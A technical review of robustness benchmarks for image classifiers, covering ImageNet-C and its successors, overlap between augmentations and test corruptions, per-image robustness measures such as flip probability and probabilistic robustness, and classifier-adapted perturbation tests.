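All four methods helped more on the overlapping types than on the others. DeepAugment has the lowest CE in both groups, so it beats the other three under any weighting of the two groups. ANT beats AugMix only if the overlapping group has more than a third of the weight. ImageNet-C gives that group 8/15, or 53%, so ANT ranks ahead of AugMix there. AugMix would be the better choice for a camera that rarely produces noise or blur.

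Border and obstruction had an overlapping score of zero with all 15 ImageNet-C types, and three of the four methods made the network worse on these two corruptions than the standard ResNet-50. A good average on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier can handle dirt on the lens or an object in the way.

Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. This would keep the average and stop double counting, but the weights would still not reflect how often each corruption occurs. If a camera's pictures are noisy most of the time, noise should have a large weight, however similar the three kinds of noise are.

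### ImageNet-C-bar and the danger of tuning to the benchmark

Researchers usually follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, but a network can get much of the same benefit from training on something that looks similar. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed this on small photographs. Networks trained on pictures overlaid with shifted, sheared or rotated copies of themselves, without any motion blur, became much better at motion blur, probably because an overlay of shifted copies looks like blur. Training on colour changes did not help.

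They then measured the similarity. A network trained without special augmentation turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the effect of a transformation is the average change it makes to these features. For a training scheme, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations *a* from the scheme and took the distance from the test corruption *c* to the nearest one:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

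Here *f* stands for the feature change, not the classifier. The distance uses the nearest transformation rather than the average one because a network can learn to handle a corruption that it sees in only a small fraction of its training images. Across 512 training schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, but it was poor for brightness.

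A training method can therefore lower the mCE by resembling the benchmark. To find out how often that had happened, Mintun and colleagues built a second fixed set, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They wrote 30 new corruptions and looked for combinations of ten that were as far as possible from the original 15 in feature space. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same average error on both sets. The new types include sparkles, a checkerboard of missing squares, wave patterns and ripples like light refracted through water. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at any results for the training methods.

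The table gives each network's average corrupted error on both sets, in per cent, and its improvement over the ordinary network, in percentage points. All the networks are ResNet-50s. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AutoAugment uses a learned list of image edits.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-C-bar |
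|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new set, every method lost at least a third of its improvement, and Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths. AugMix and Patch Gaussian had nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, but they are more than four points apart on the new set. Results on single corruptions varied even more. DeepAugment combined with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points, but cut the error on one kind of sparkle by only about two.

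The drop in the table comes mostly from the training methods, not from the new set being harder. Five networks that owe their performance mainly to their design or to extra training data showed no such pattern. Three had lower errors on the new set and two had slightly higher ones. The new set is still a severe test, because Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions for their dissimilarity to the original ones, and plasma noise is rare in photographs.

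They recommend treating corruptions as a small dataset, with some types used to develop a method and other, dissimilar types held back for the final test. They consider the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development too similar to the other 15 for this purpose. The case for a fixed average still holds, but only if there are at least two fixed sets and the researcher does not tune to the second.

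### Corruptions that follow the scene

Most ImageNet-C corruptions treat a photograph as a flat sheet, while real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby fence. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point. Their fog follows the standard optical model

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

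where *R* is the clean picture, *A* the light of the surrounding air, *d* the distance to the point shown at pixel *x*, and β the thickness of the fog. If half the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, a quarter gets through from 20 metres and a sixteenth from 40. Their motion blur smears near objects more than far ones, and their focus blur keeps either the near or the far part of the scene sharp.

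ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate depth when they made ImageNet-3DCC. They checked this approach on 1,280 pictures with known depth, corrupting them once with the true depth and once with the estimated depth. The errors of a network that predicts the orientation of surfaces had a correlation of 0.79 between the two versions. For each corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted the strength until the average structural similarity between clean and corrupted pictures was the same in both benchmarks.

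Kar and colleagues scored networks on ImageNet-3DCC by mCE relative to AlexNet, as on ImageNet-C. The general trends were similar, but some differences matter when choosing a training method. ANT had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C but about the same on ImageNet-3DCC, where adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less. They did not balance the corruption types either, and suggest weighting them in future.

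Researchers have not settled whether scores on programmed corruptions predict performance on photographs with real defects. Mintun and colleagues cite two studies that reached conflicting conclusions, and suggest that the answer depends on how closely the programmed corruptions resemble the real ones.

### ImageNet-C scores in 2025 and 2026

The best scores have fallen far since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data and reused for many tasks. It has 6.7 billion weights and was trained on unlabelled images. To test it as a classifier, its developers froze those weights and trained a single linear layer on the labelled ImageNet photographs. The resulting classifier had an mCE of 19.6, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50.

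DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average corrupted error of at most about 18%, since AlexNet's error on the 15 corruption types ranges from 56.5% to 92.3%. ResNet-50's average corrupted error is about 61%. On clean pictures, DINOv3's error is 11.6%, about half of ResNet-50's 23.9%, so errors have fallen faster on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because DINOv3 took in pictures 512 pixels wide and ResNet-50 pictures 224 pixels wide.

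Other foundation models scored under the same procedure as DINOv3 reached 22.7 (PEcore), 24.1 (DINOv2) and 30.0 (SigLIP 2). Two years earlier, *DINOv2* (2023) listed 45.3 for OpenCLIP and 56.6 for the first DINO, both with 224-pixel images. Adapting to the test images, which none of these networks did, can lower the error further. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still calls ImageNet-C a standard benchmark, and cites evidence that fine-tuning a network pretrained on a large dataset makes it much more robust than training one from scratch.

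Recent papers tend to report scores on several fixed sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that favours the parts of a network whose internal values change least under corruption. It reports clean accuracy and mCE on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNetV2-C, which applies the original 15 corruption types to newer photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 has mCE scores of 76.7, 79.4, 73.2 and 83.1 on these sets, in that order. Its ImageNet-C score is the same as in 2019, and a fixed set is supposed to make such comparisons possible. ConvNeXt-Base, a more modern design, scores 53.6 on ImageNet-C.

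The extra columns are useful. The method of Yang and colleagues lowers the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raises it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. A reader who saw only the ImageNet-C result would conclude that the method helps on corruptions in general.

### LAION-C and training data from the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures how well a network handles unfamiliar images. In 2019, a network trained on ImageNet had few heavily blurred or compressed images in its training data. Networks now train on enormous web collections such as LAION, where such images are common, so a good score may show only that the training data included the same corruption.

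The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data. First, searching LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Second, modern networks' scores had levelled off near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, but were still widely spread on LAION-C. This is the weakest evidence, because a test can also be hard when the corruptions leave little to see in the pictures. Third, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures by the features a network extracts from them, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

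LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 273 photographs from each of 16 classes, which gives about 131,000 pictures. Li and colleagues set the strengths so that accuracy runs from nearly perfect down to guessing. To check that the pictures could still be classified, they trained one large network on the distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Most of the pictures therefore still held enough information to be classified, although stickers and mosaic may be too hard at the highest strengths.

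They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, with 11,400 trials in all. In each trial, the person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. High scores earned a cash bonus. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 |
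| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 |

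Across all six distortions, the best model, a large network called EVA-G, got 67.5% right. The average person got 47.0%, and the best people got 55.2%. The last figure slightly overstates human performance, because each participant saw only two distortions and the figure combines the best score on each. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got 19.9%, and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 54.1% and 50.2%. In the 2017 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, light noise halved a network's accuracy but hardly affected people. The best networks now match or beat people on distortions they were probably never trained on.

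The networks may succeed without recognising the object. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks rely on the background. People and networks also tended to fail on different pictures. The agreement between their errors stayed below about 0.45, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

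For the company with a million photographs, it doesn't matter whether a network handles blur because it generalises well or because it has seen a lot of blurred pictures, so the objection of Li and colleagues doesn't weaken the expected-accuracy argument. It does undermine Hendrycks and Dietterich's other intended use, which was to measure how classifiers cope with new corruptions. LAION-C suits that second use but is of little help in estimating expected accuracy, since its corruptions, such as covering a picture in 600 stickers, hardly ever occur in real photographs.

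The two benchmarks still rank networks in largely the same order. Li and colleagues ranked 40 networks, all with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between the two rankings, so about 83% of pairs are in the same order on both. In the other 17%, the network that scores better on ImageNet-C does worse on distortions that neither network is likely to have been trained on.

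## The case for scoring each image separately

A company that sorts a million photographs a month can choose a classifier by its average error, but someone who relies on the label of one photograph needs to know how often the classifier fails on that photograph. ImageNet-C provides part of this information because it tests each photograph in 75 corrupted versions, but the standard scores average the results over all the photographs.

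### What the average discards

Number the photographs from 1 to *N* and the settings from 1 to *K*. Let *z* with the subscripts *i* and *k* be 1 if the classifier mislabels photograph *i* in setting *k*, and 0 if it is right. The average corrupted error *e* is the sum of all these values divided by *NK*, and we can add them up one photograph at a time:

$$e=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_{i,k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_{i,k}$$

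The failure rate of photograph *i*, written *r*ᵢ, is the share of settings in which the classifier gets it wrong. The average corrupted error is the mean of these rates, so it doesn't depend on how the failures are spread over the photographs. The mCE doesn't either, but it gives more weight to errors on the corruption types where AlexNet made fewer errors.

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 images in 75 settings. Classifier A mislabels the same 20 images in every setting and makes no other errors. Classifier B mislabels every image in 15 settings and labels it correctly in the other 60. Both make 1,500 errors in 7,500 predictions, or 20%, but A labels 80 images correctly in every setting, while B has no such images.

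A table of errors for each setting may not separate A and B either. If B's bad settings are the same for every image, such as the three kinds of noise at all five severities, the table shows an error of 100% in those 15 settings and 0% in the rest. But if the bad settings vary from image to image, B can have an error of 20% in every setting, as A does.

The two classifiers need different remedies. Suppose a camera takes three pictures of the same object, each in a randomly chosen setting, and the user accepts a label that at least two of them share. With B, the chance of not getting the right label falls from 20% to about 10%. With A, it stays at 20% because A gets the same objects wrong every time, so it would be better to find those objects and have a person label them.

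The average does set limits on the share of images that fail at least once. Call this share *F*. An image that never fails adds 0 to the sum of failure rates, and any other image adds at most 1, so *e* cannot be larger than *F*. An image that fails at all has a failure rate of at least 1/*K*, so *e* is at least *F*/*K*. Together these give

$$e\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min(1,\,Ke)$$

Classifier A is at the lower limit for the share of images that fail in at least one setting, and classifier B is at the upper limit. With 75 settings, the upper limit reaches 100% once the average error passes 1.33%. An average error of 20% therefore means only that between 20% and 100% of the images fail in at least one setting.

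Errors on individual corruption types narrow the range. ResNet-50's error on impulse noise averages about 77% over the five severities, so its error is at least that high at one or more of them. At least 77% of the photographs are therefore misclassified in at least one setting, and at most 23% are classified correctly in all 75. Its error on brightness averages about 32%, so at most 32% of the photographs are misclassified in all 75 settings. The published figures don't show where the actual percentages fall within these limits.

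To calculate the error for a setting, the scoring program already compares each prediction with its label. Saving the result of every comparison as a single bit would take less than half a megabyte per classifier and would show whether the classifier is more like A or more like B. The record would still be coarse for any one photograph, since it has only one random draw per setting.

### Flip probability on ImageNet-P

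Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-P alongside ImageNet-C to measure whether a prediction stays the same when a picture changes slightly. They made sequences of more than 30 frames from each validation photograph, using ten types of perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. Each sequence starts with the clean photograph. In most types, each later frame slightly alters the one before it. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. In the two noise types, each later frame adds a little fresh noise to the clean photograph.

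Take *m* sequences of *n* frames each. For sequence *i*, count the frames on which the prediction of the classifier *f* differs from its prediction on the frame before, and divide by the *n* − 1 comparisons. The result is the share *q* for that sequence, and the flip probability is the mean of these shares:

$$\text{FP}=\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_m}{m},\qquad q_i=\frac{\#\{j\ge 2:\ f(x_{i,j})\neq f(x_{i,j-1})\}}{n-1}$$

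Here *x* with subscripts *i* and *j* is frame *j* of sequence *i*, and # is the number of frames that meet the condition. For the noise sequences, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous one, because successive noisy frames have no order. Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten types is the mean flip rate.

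ResNet-18's flip probability on scaling sequences was 15.6%, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet. At ResNet-18's rate, the predicted label changes almost five times on average in a 31-frame sequence, while the object grows or shrinks only a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that such erratic predictions undermine users' trust.

The share *q* describes one photograph, but the benchmark averages it over all of them. Like the average corrupted error, the published score therefore doesn't show how much the results vary between photographs. A flip probability of 15.6% may come from a few photographs whose predicted labels change constantly or from occasional changes in all of them.

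Comparing neighbouring frames can also give a low flip probability to a sequence that the classifier mostly mislabels. If the classifier is right on the first three of 31 frames, then changes to a wrong label and keeps it until the end, it has flipped once in 30 comparisons. The flip probability is 3.3%, although the classifier mislabelled 28 frames.

### The smallest corruption that causes an error

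Another way to score an image is to find how much corruption it takes before the classifier gets it wrong. Hosseini and colleagues did this for a commercial service, adding noise in steps of 5%. *DeepCert* does it more finely for haze, blur and contrast, on a strength scale from 0 to 1. It first checks that the classifier labels the clean image correctly, then tries strength 0.5. It tries 0.25 next if the classifier is wrong and 0.75 if the classifier is right. It keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine halvings.

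The table shows the haze density at which two small networks first failed on six pictures of speed-limit signs. Network 1A labelled 81.6% of the clean test pictures correctly, and network 1B 84.7%.

| Picture | Network 1A | Network 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

1A withstood more haze than 1B on four of the six pictures and less on the other two. On picture 114, it withstood twice as much. Six selected pictures are too few to rank the networks, but they show that the more robust network can differ from sign to sign.

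Halving the interval works only if the classifier fails at every strength above its first failure. *DeepCert* therefore also uses a verification program, Marabou, which treats the haze density as an unknown. For a clean pixel value *x* and a haze colour *C*, the hazy value at density ε is (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*. Marabou searches for a density between 0 and a chosen limit at which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no such density exists, the classifier labels the image correctly over the whole range.

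The two methods agreed on all 30 traffic signs that the researchers checked but disagreed on one CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck. The network first made a mistake at a density of 0.0723, where it called the truck a car. It was right again at 0.18 and 0.2, and at 0.365 it called the truck a bird. The halving search reported 0.365, about five times the true threshold, because the network was wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25, and the search never tested densities below 0.25.

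A list of thresholds shows how robustness varies from image to image, while a flip probability averaged over photographs does not. If each image has a single threshold, the accuracy at density 0.4 is the share of images whose threshold is above 0.4. *DeepCert* uses such lists to draw accuracy curves for whole networks and to identify the signs that fail in unusually light haze.

### The probability that a prediction survives

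A threshold says nothing about how often a corruption of that strength causes an error, which matters when the corruption has a random element. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, define the robustness of one input *x* as the probability that a random distortion δ leaves the prediction unchanged:

$$R(x)=1-P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big)$$

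They contrast this with corruption error, which gives no probability of misclassification for a single sample.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use the same definition with Gaussian noise. They compare two images, A and B, where the classifier correctly labels 99% of the slightly altered versions of A but only 1% of those of B. A worst-case test treats both images alike because each has at least one altered version that the classifier gets wrong, but the probability of a correct label shows that B is far more vulnerable.

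They conclude that robustness depends on both the classifier and the image. In CIFAR-10, the least robust images tended to have dull colours and an object that resembled its background, while the most robust had bright objects that stood out. One would therefore expect a classifier to fail on a picture of a white boat on a grey sea. Robustness also differed between classes, and a ResNet-18 was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes.

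The classifier's confidence was a poor substitute for measuring each image's robustness. Han and colleagues trained a small network to tell robust images from vulnerable ones from the pictures, and it was right 92% of the time. A network trained to separate high-confidence from low-confidence images was right only 58% of the time, so confidence is much less closely tied to anything visible in the picture.

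A tester can also set a tolerance and count the images that meet it. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, call a classifier robust on an image if, with a stated level of confidence, it fails on less than a tolerated share of random perturbations, usually 5%. Their program draws perturbed copies of the image one at a time and stops when the estimated success rate is clearly above or below 95%.

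They tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, rotated by up to 35 degrees in either direction. It labelled 76.8% of randomly rotated images correctly. The program certified only 32.0% of the images at a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 99.99%, and the network labelled only 26.9% correctly at every angle on a grid. The average error of 23.2% was therefore spread over nearly three quarters of the images, so this network is much more like classifier B than classifier A.

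### Averaging the probabilities again

A study that measures a probability for each image but reports only the mean doesn't show how much that probability varies between images. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of the clean test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. For ResNet-50, the probabilistic robustness figures were 72.32% and 40.74%.

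These figures are averages over images. For motion blur, 40.20% could mean that each tissue image has about a 40% chance of a correct label, or that the network always labels the same 40% of images correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Taking another picture could help a pathologist in the first case but not in the second.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 0.03 on each pixel value. Among the images that the model labelled correctly without noise, the average probability of a correct label under noise was 97.64%, and 89.82% of those images had a probability of at least 99%.

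Together, the two published figures imply that about a tenth of the images account for most of the failures, and that the average failure rate in that tenth is between 14% and 23%. If the failures had been spread evenly, every image would have had a probability of 97.64% and none would have reached 99%.

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, 2019) had already proposed a similar measure as a practical alternative to worst-case guarantees. Under its definition, a network is robust if it is stable with at least a chosen probability on inputs drawn from their ordinary distribution. This still gives one number for a whole set, but the number is the share of inputs that pass a stability test, with each input tested separately.

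### The case at hand

The main argument for these measures is that a safety claim is about a particular case. A doctor who reads the label on a patient's tissue image wants to know whether that label would change if the focus were slightly off. A 20% error rate over a test set answers this only if nothing more is known about the image. With classifier A, the risk for each image is either 0% or 100%, so the average is wrong for every image.

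Supporters of the probability measures accept some risk of failure. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend cite an international safety standard according to which some risk remains after every precaution. They compare a classifier with a wireless network, which is still useful if it loses messages rarely enough. A tolerance of 5% for each image also allows occasional failures, but it is stricter than an average error of 5%, which could include images that always fail.

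However, the patient's image is not in the test set, so a record of failures on the 7,180 test images does not give its failure rate. The doctor has to either measure the new image itself or reason from similar images. The findings of Han and colleagues on dull colours and low contrast might allow the second approach.

The robustness of a new image can be measured without a label, because it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes calculating how far each incoming image is from a change of prediction and rejecting the image if the distance is too small. The distance also gives some indication of whether the prediction is correct, and the paper reports that rejecting images this way can improve a network's accuracy as well as protect it from adversarial examples.

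### The cost of measuring each image

Each verification call in the run-time method took 11 seconds on average, on a test network with only 100 neurons that recognized handwritten digits. The time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so this kind of check would take too long on a network the size of ResNet-50.

Schweimer and Scher calculate exact probabilities for decision trees, which classify by comparing one input value at a time with a threshold. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the robustness of an input is the total probability of the boxes that have the same label as the input. Two input values with three thresholds each give 16 boxes. An ImageNet-C image has 150,528 input values, and even one threshold for each would give 2 to the power of 150,528 boxes.

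Random sampling works for any classifier but takes many predictions. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image for a stable estimate. Testing a ResNet-18 on 50 small images this way took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor, or about 24 seconds per image. At that rate, 50,000 images would take about two weeks for a single strength of noise.

They found a much faster method by treating the classifier as approximately linear near the image. With only two classes, let *g*(*x*) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other one, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. The probability that the prediction survives is then

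$$R(x)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the denominator measures how much the noise typically moves the score difference. If the lead is twice the typical movement, the prediction survives 97.7% of the time. With twice as much noise it survives 84.1% of the time. More classes require a joint distribution, because noise that pushes an image past one class boundary may push it past another too, and adding the probabilities would count some failures twice.

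One version of the method uses the slope at the image itself, which took 2 seconds for the 50 images. A more accurate version averages the slope over five noisy copies, which took 6 seconds. Both become less accurate as the noise grows, so they suit light noise better than the severity 5 noise in ImageNet-C.

*PRoA* takes a lot of computation partly because its standard of proof is high. For a ResNet on ImageNet, it used an average of 5,820 rotated copies and about 16 seconds per image, whereas ImageNet-C uses 75 copies per image for all its corruptions together. By the paper's formula, an image whose copies all pass needs about 3,800 of them at a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 99.99%. A test that fixes the number of copies in advance could reach the same confidence with 180 copies and no failures, but it would reject nearly every image with a true failure rate of 2%.

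Scoring each image separately takes little extra computation when comparing whole classifiers, because the 75 results per image already exist. Claims about a single image need more computation, because 75 random copies leave a standard error of up to 5.8 percentage points, which is too much to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%.

### Stable mistakes

A classifier that calls a cat a dog on the clean picture and on every noisy copy has a flip probability of zero. Any measure that compares a prediction only with the classifier's earlier prediction needs no label, but it cannot detect an error that stays the same.

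The literature is inconsistent about whether robustness means a correct prediction or only an unchanged one. The medical study's formula compares predictions with the true label, but its text describes the probability that the prediction stays the same. *PRoA* defines robustness by the true label, but its program checks only whether the outputs stay close to those for the unaltered image. For changes in colour saturation, it certified 96.4% of the images, although the network labelled only 93.9% of randomly altered ones correctly, so the network probably gave some certified images the same wrong label before and after the change.

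Even a measure that uses labels can go wrong in this way if the label happens to be the classifier's default. In the traffic-sign tests, haze hardly affected the results for one class. At density 1, haze turns every picture into a blank image of one colour, and the most accurate networks assigned that image to this class. They therefore classified its signs correctly even when the signs were no longer visible.

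Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude stable mistakes by measuring robustness only on images that the classifier labels correctly without noise. They argue that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness, and they corrected an earlier group's code that had included images misclassified without noise.

If robustness is scored only on images that a classifier labels correctly without noise, the classifier can improve its score by getting the difficult images wrong from the start. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.85% and a robustness of 97.64% under light noise, while a network trained on worst-case perturbations had a clean accuracy of 83.83% and a robustness of 99.63%. Multiplying clean accuracy by robustness gives the share of all images labelled correctly both before and after noise, about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the other. The ordinary network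 is therefore better on lightly noisy images, despite its lower robustness score. With noise of up to 0.12, the ordinary network's share falls to about 45% and the other's to about 80%. A per-image score should therefore be reported with clean accuracy.

### Which random perturbations to use

The probability that an image keeps its right label depends on how the perturbations are distributed. Under the same bound of 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* kept the right label on 47.07% of copies with uniform noise, 30.6% with Gaussian noise and 29.79% with Laplace noise, which has more frequent large values. The choice of noise mattered much less for the network trained on worst-case perturbations, which kept the right label on 94.85%, 91.54% and 91.29% of copies, respectively.

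Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that a tester rarely knows the true distribution of the noise. Testers conventionally use Gaussian or uniform noise and are supposed to replace it with a distribution based on evidence from the application, but that evidence usually does not exist. They propose reporting the lowest probability of a correct classification over a family of distributions. Their program draws noise from a mixture of several Gaussian distributions and adjusts the mixture on the training images to cause as many errors as possible, changing each pixel by at most 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. It then measures the classifier on test images with noise from that mixture.

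On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average probability of survival was 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise. It was 76.29% under the mixture that the program found. An attack computed separately for each image left 3.10%.

The figure of 76.29% is not a true minimum. In that experiment the noise could depend on both the image and its label. When the researchers let it depend only on the label, the probability fell to 64.88%, even though this narrower choice should not be able to do more harm. The program had evidently missed worse distributions in the wider family. Its result still gives reason to be cautious about the conventional figures.

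A company with a large stream of photographs can at least count how often they are blurred or noisy. For a single tissue image, the relevant distribution covers the ways that picture might have come out, and a hospital usually has only the one picture from which to estimate it.

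## The case for choosing the perturbation separately for each image

According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply the same preset severity levels to every image because they are designed more for controlled variation than for physical realism.

A single setting can be too weak for some photographs and destroy others. If thick fog has erased a white boat on a grey sea, we learn nothing about the classifier from an error on that picture, because a person couldn't name the boat either. We also learn little from a correct label for a close-up of a zebra in the same fog, since the stripes are still plain. Supporters of adapted tests would change each photograph as far as possible while its label is still correct, in whatever way is hardest for the classifier being tested.

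Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, add an argument about overfitting. If researchers keep ranking their methods on the same published images, the winner may simply be the method that fits those images best. They want testers to generate new images for each test, preferably taking into account the classifier being tested.

### Foundation Model-oriented Robustness step by step

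The method handles one photograph at a time. It uses VQGAN, an image generator that can encode a picture as a compact set of numbers and decode such a set into a picture.

1. The program works out which small change to the encoding would most increase the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability.
2. It makes that change, with a step size of 0.001, and decodes the result into a new picture.
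3. Three foundation models label the new picture. They are CLIP, CoCa and a version of ConvNeXt from a leaderboard of robust networks.
4. If a majority still gives the original label, the program keeps the new picture and repeats the process from there. Otherwise it returns to the last picture that passed the vote and stops.
5. It also stops after 50 steps.

If even the first altered picture fails the vote, the program keeps the original photograph. In symbols, for a classifier *f*, a photograph *x* with label *y*, and a vote *h*, the program looks for

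$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')=y$$

among the pictures *x*′ that the generator can reach from *x* within the budget. It does not stop at the classifier's first mistake. Because each step builds on the one before, the final picture is a good candidate for the worst case but not a proven one.

The score is the accuracy on the altered pictures divided by the accuracy on the clean ones:

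$$\text{FMR}=\frac{\text{perturbed accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\times 100\%$$

Most of the foundation models still recognise each altered picture, so a low score shows how far the classifier falls short of them. The table gives the results on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 81.67 | 54.93 | 67.26 |
| Twins | 80.53 | 46.47 | 57.71 |
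| ConvNeXt | 82.05 | 45.44 | 55.38 |
| DeiT | 78.57 | 41.18 | 52.41 |
| ViT | 82.40 | 39.57 | 48.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.26 | 30.59 | 40.11 |

ViT and Swin differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy on clean photographs, but Swin is 15 points more accurate on the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ResNet-50 does badly partly because it was trained without the strong data augmentation that is usual for the newer networks.

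### Overfitting to ImageNet-C

Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 networks trained with methods that had given good results on ImageNet-C. The table includes discrete adversarial training (DAT), which trains a network on harmful changes to an encoded version of each image.

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Perturbed accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.20 | 30.59 | 40.11 |
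| Stylized pictures | 45.19 | 30.55 | 40.07 |
| ANT | 50.41 | 30.61 | 40.14 |
| DeepAugment | 52.60 | 33.24 | 43.59 |
| AugMix | 48.31 | 38.89 | 50.68 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 58.10 | 42.60 | 55.56 |
| DAT | 68.00 | 52.57 | 68.66 |

ANT gains 11 points on ImageNet-C and almost nothing on the adapted test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ANT and stylized training merely fit the benchmark well. That conclusion may be too strong, because ImageNet-C's corruptions do not depend on the classifier, whereas the adapted test searches for the classifier's weak points. A method might therefore help against random corruptions in general and still fail on the adapted test.

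*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) defends the fixed benchmark. AugMix and DeepAugment use alterations that are not among ImageNet-C's corruptions, yet combining them greatly improved results on ImageNet-C and gave the lowest error on a set of real blurry photographs. Results on the adapted test partly support this, since the same combination comes second only to DAT.

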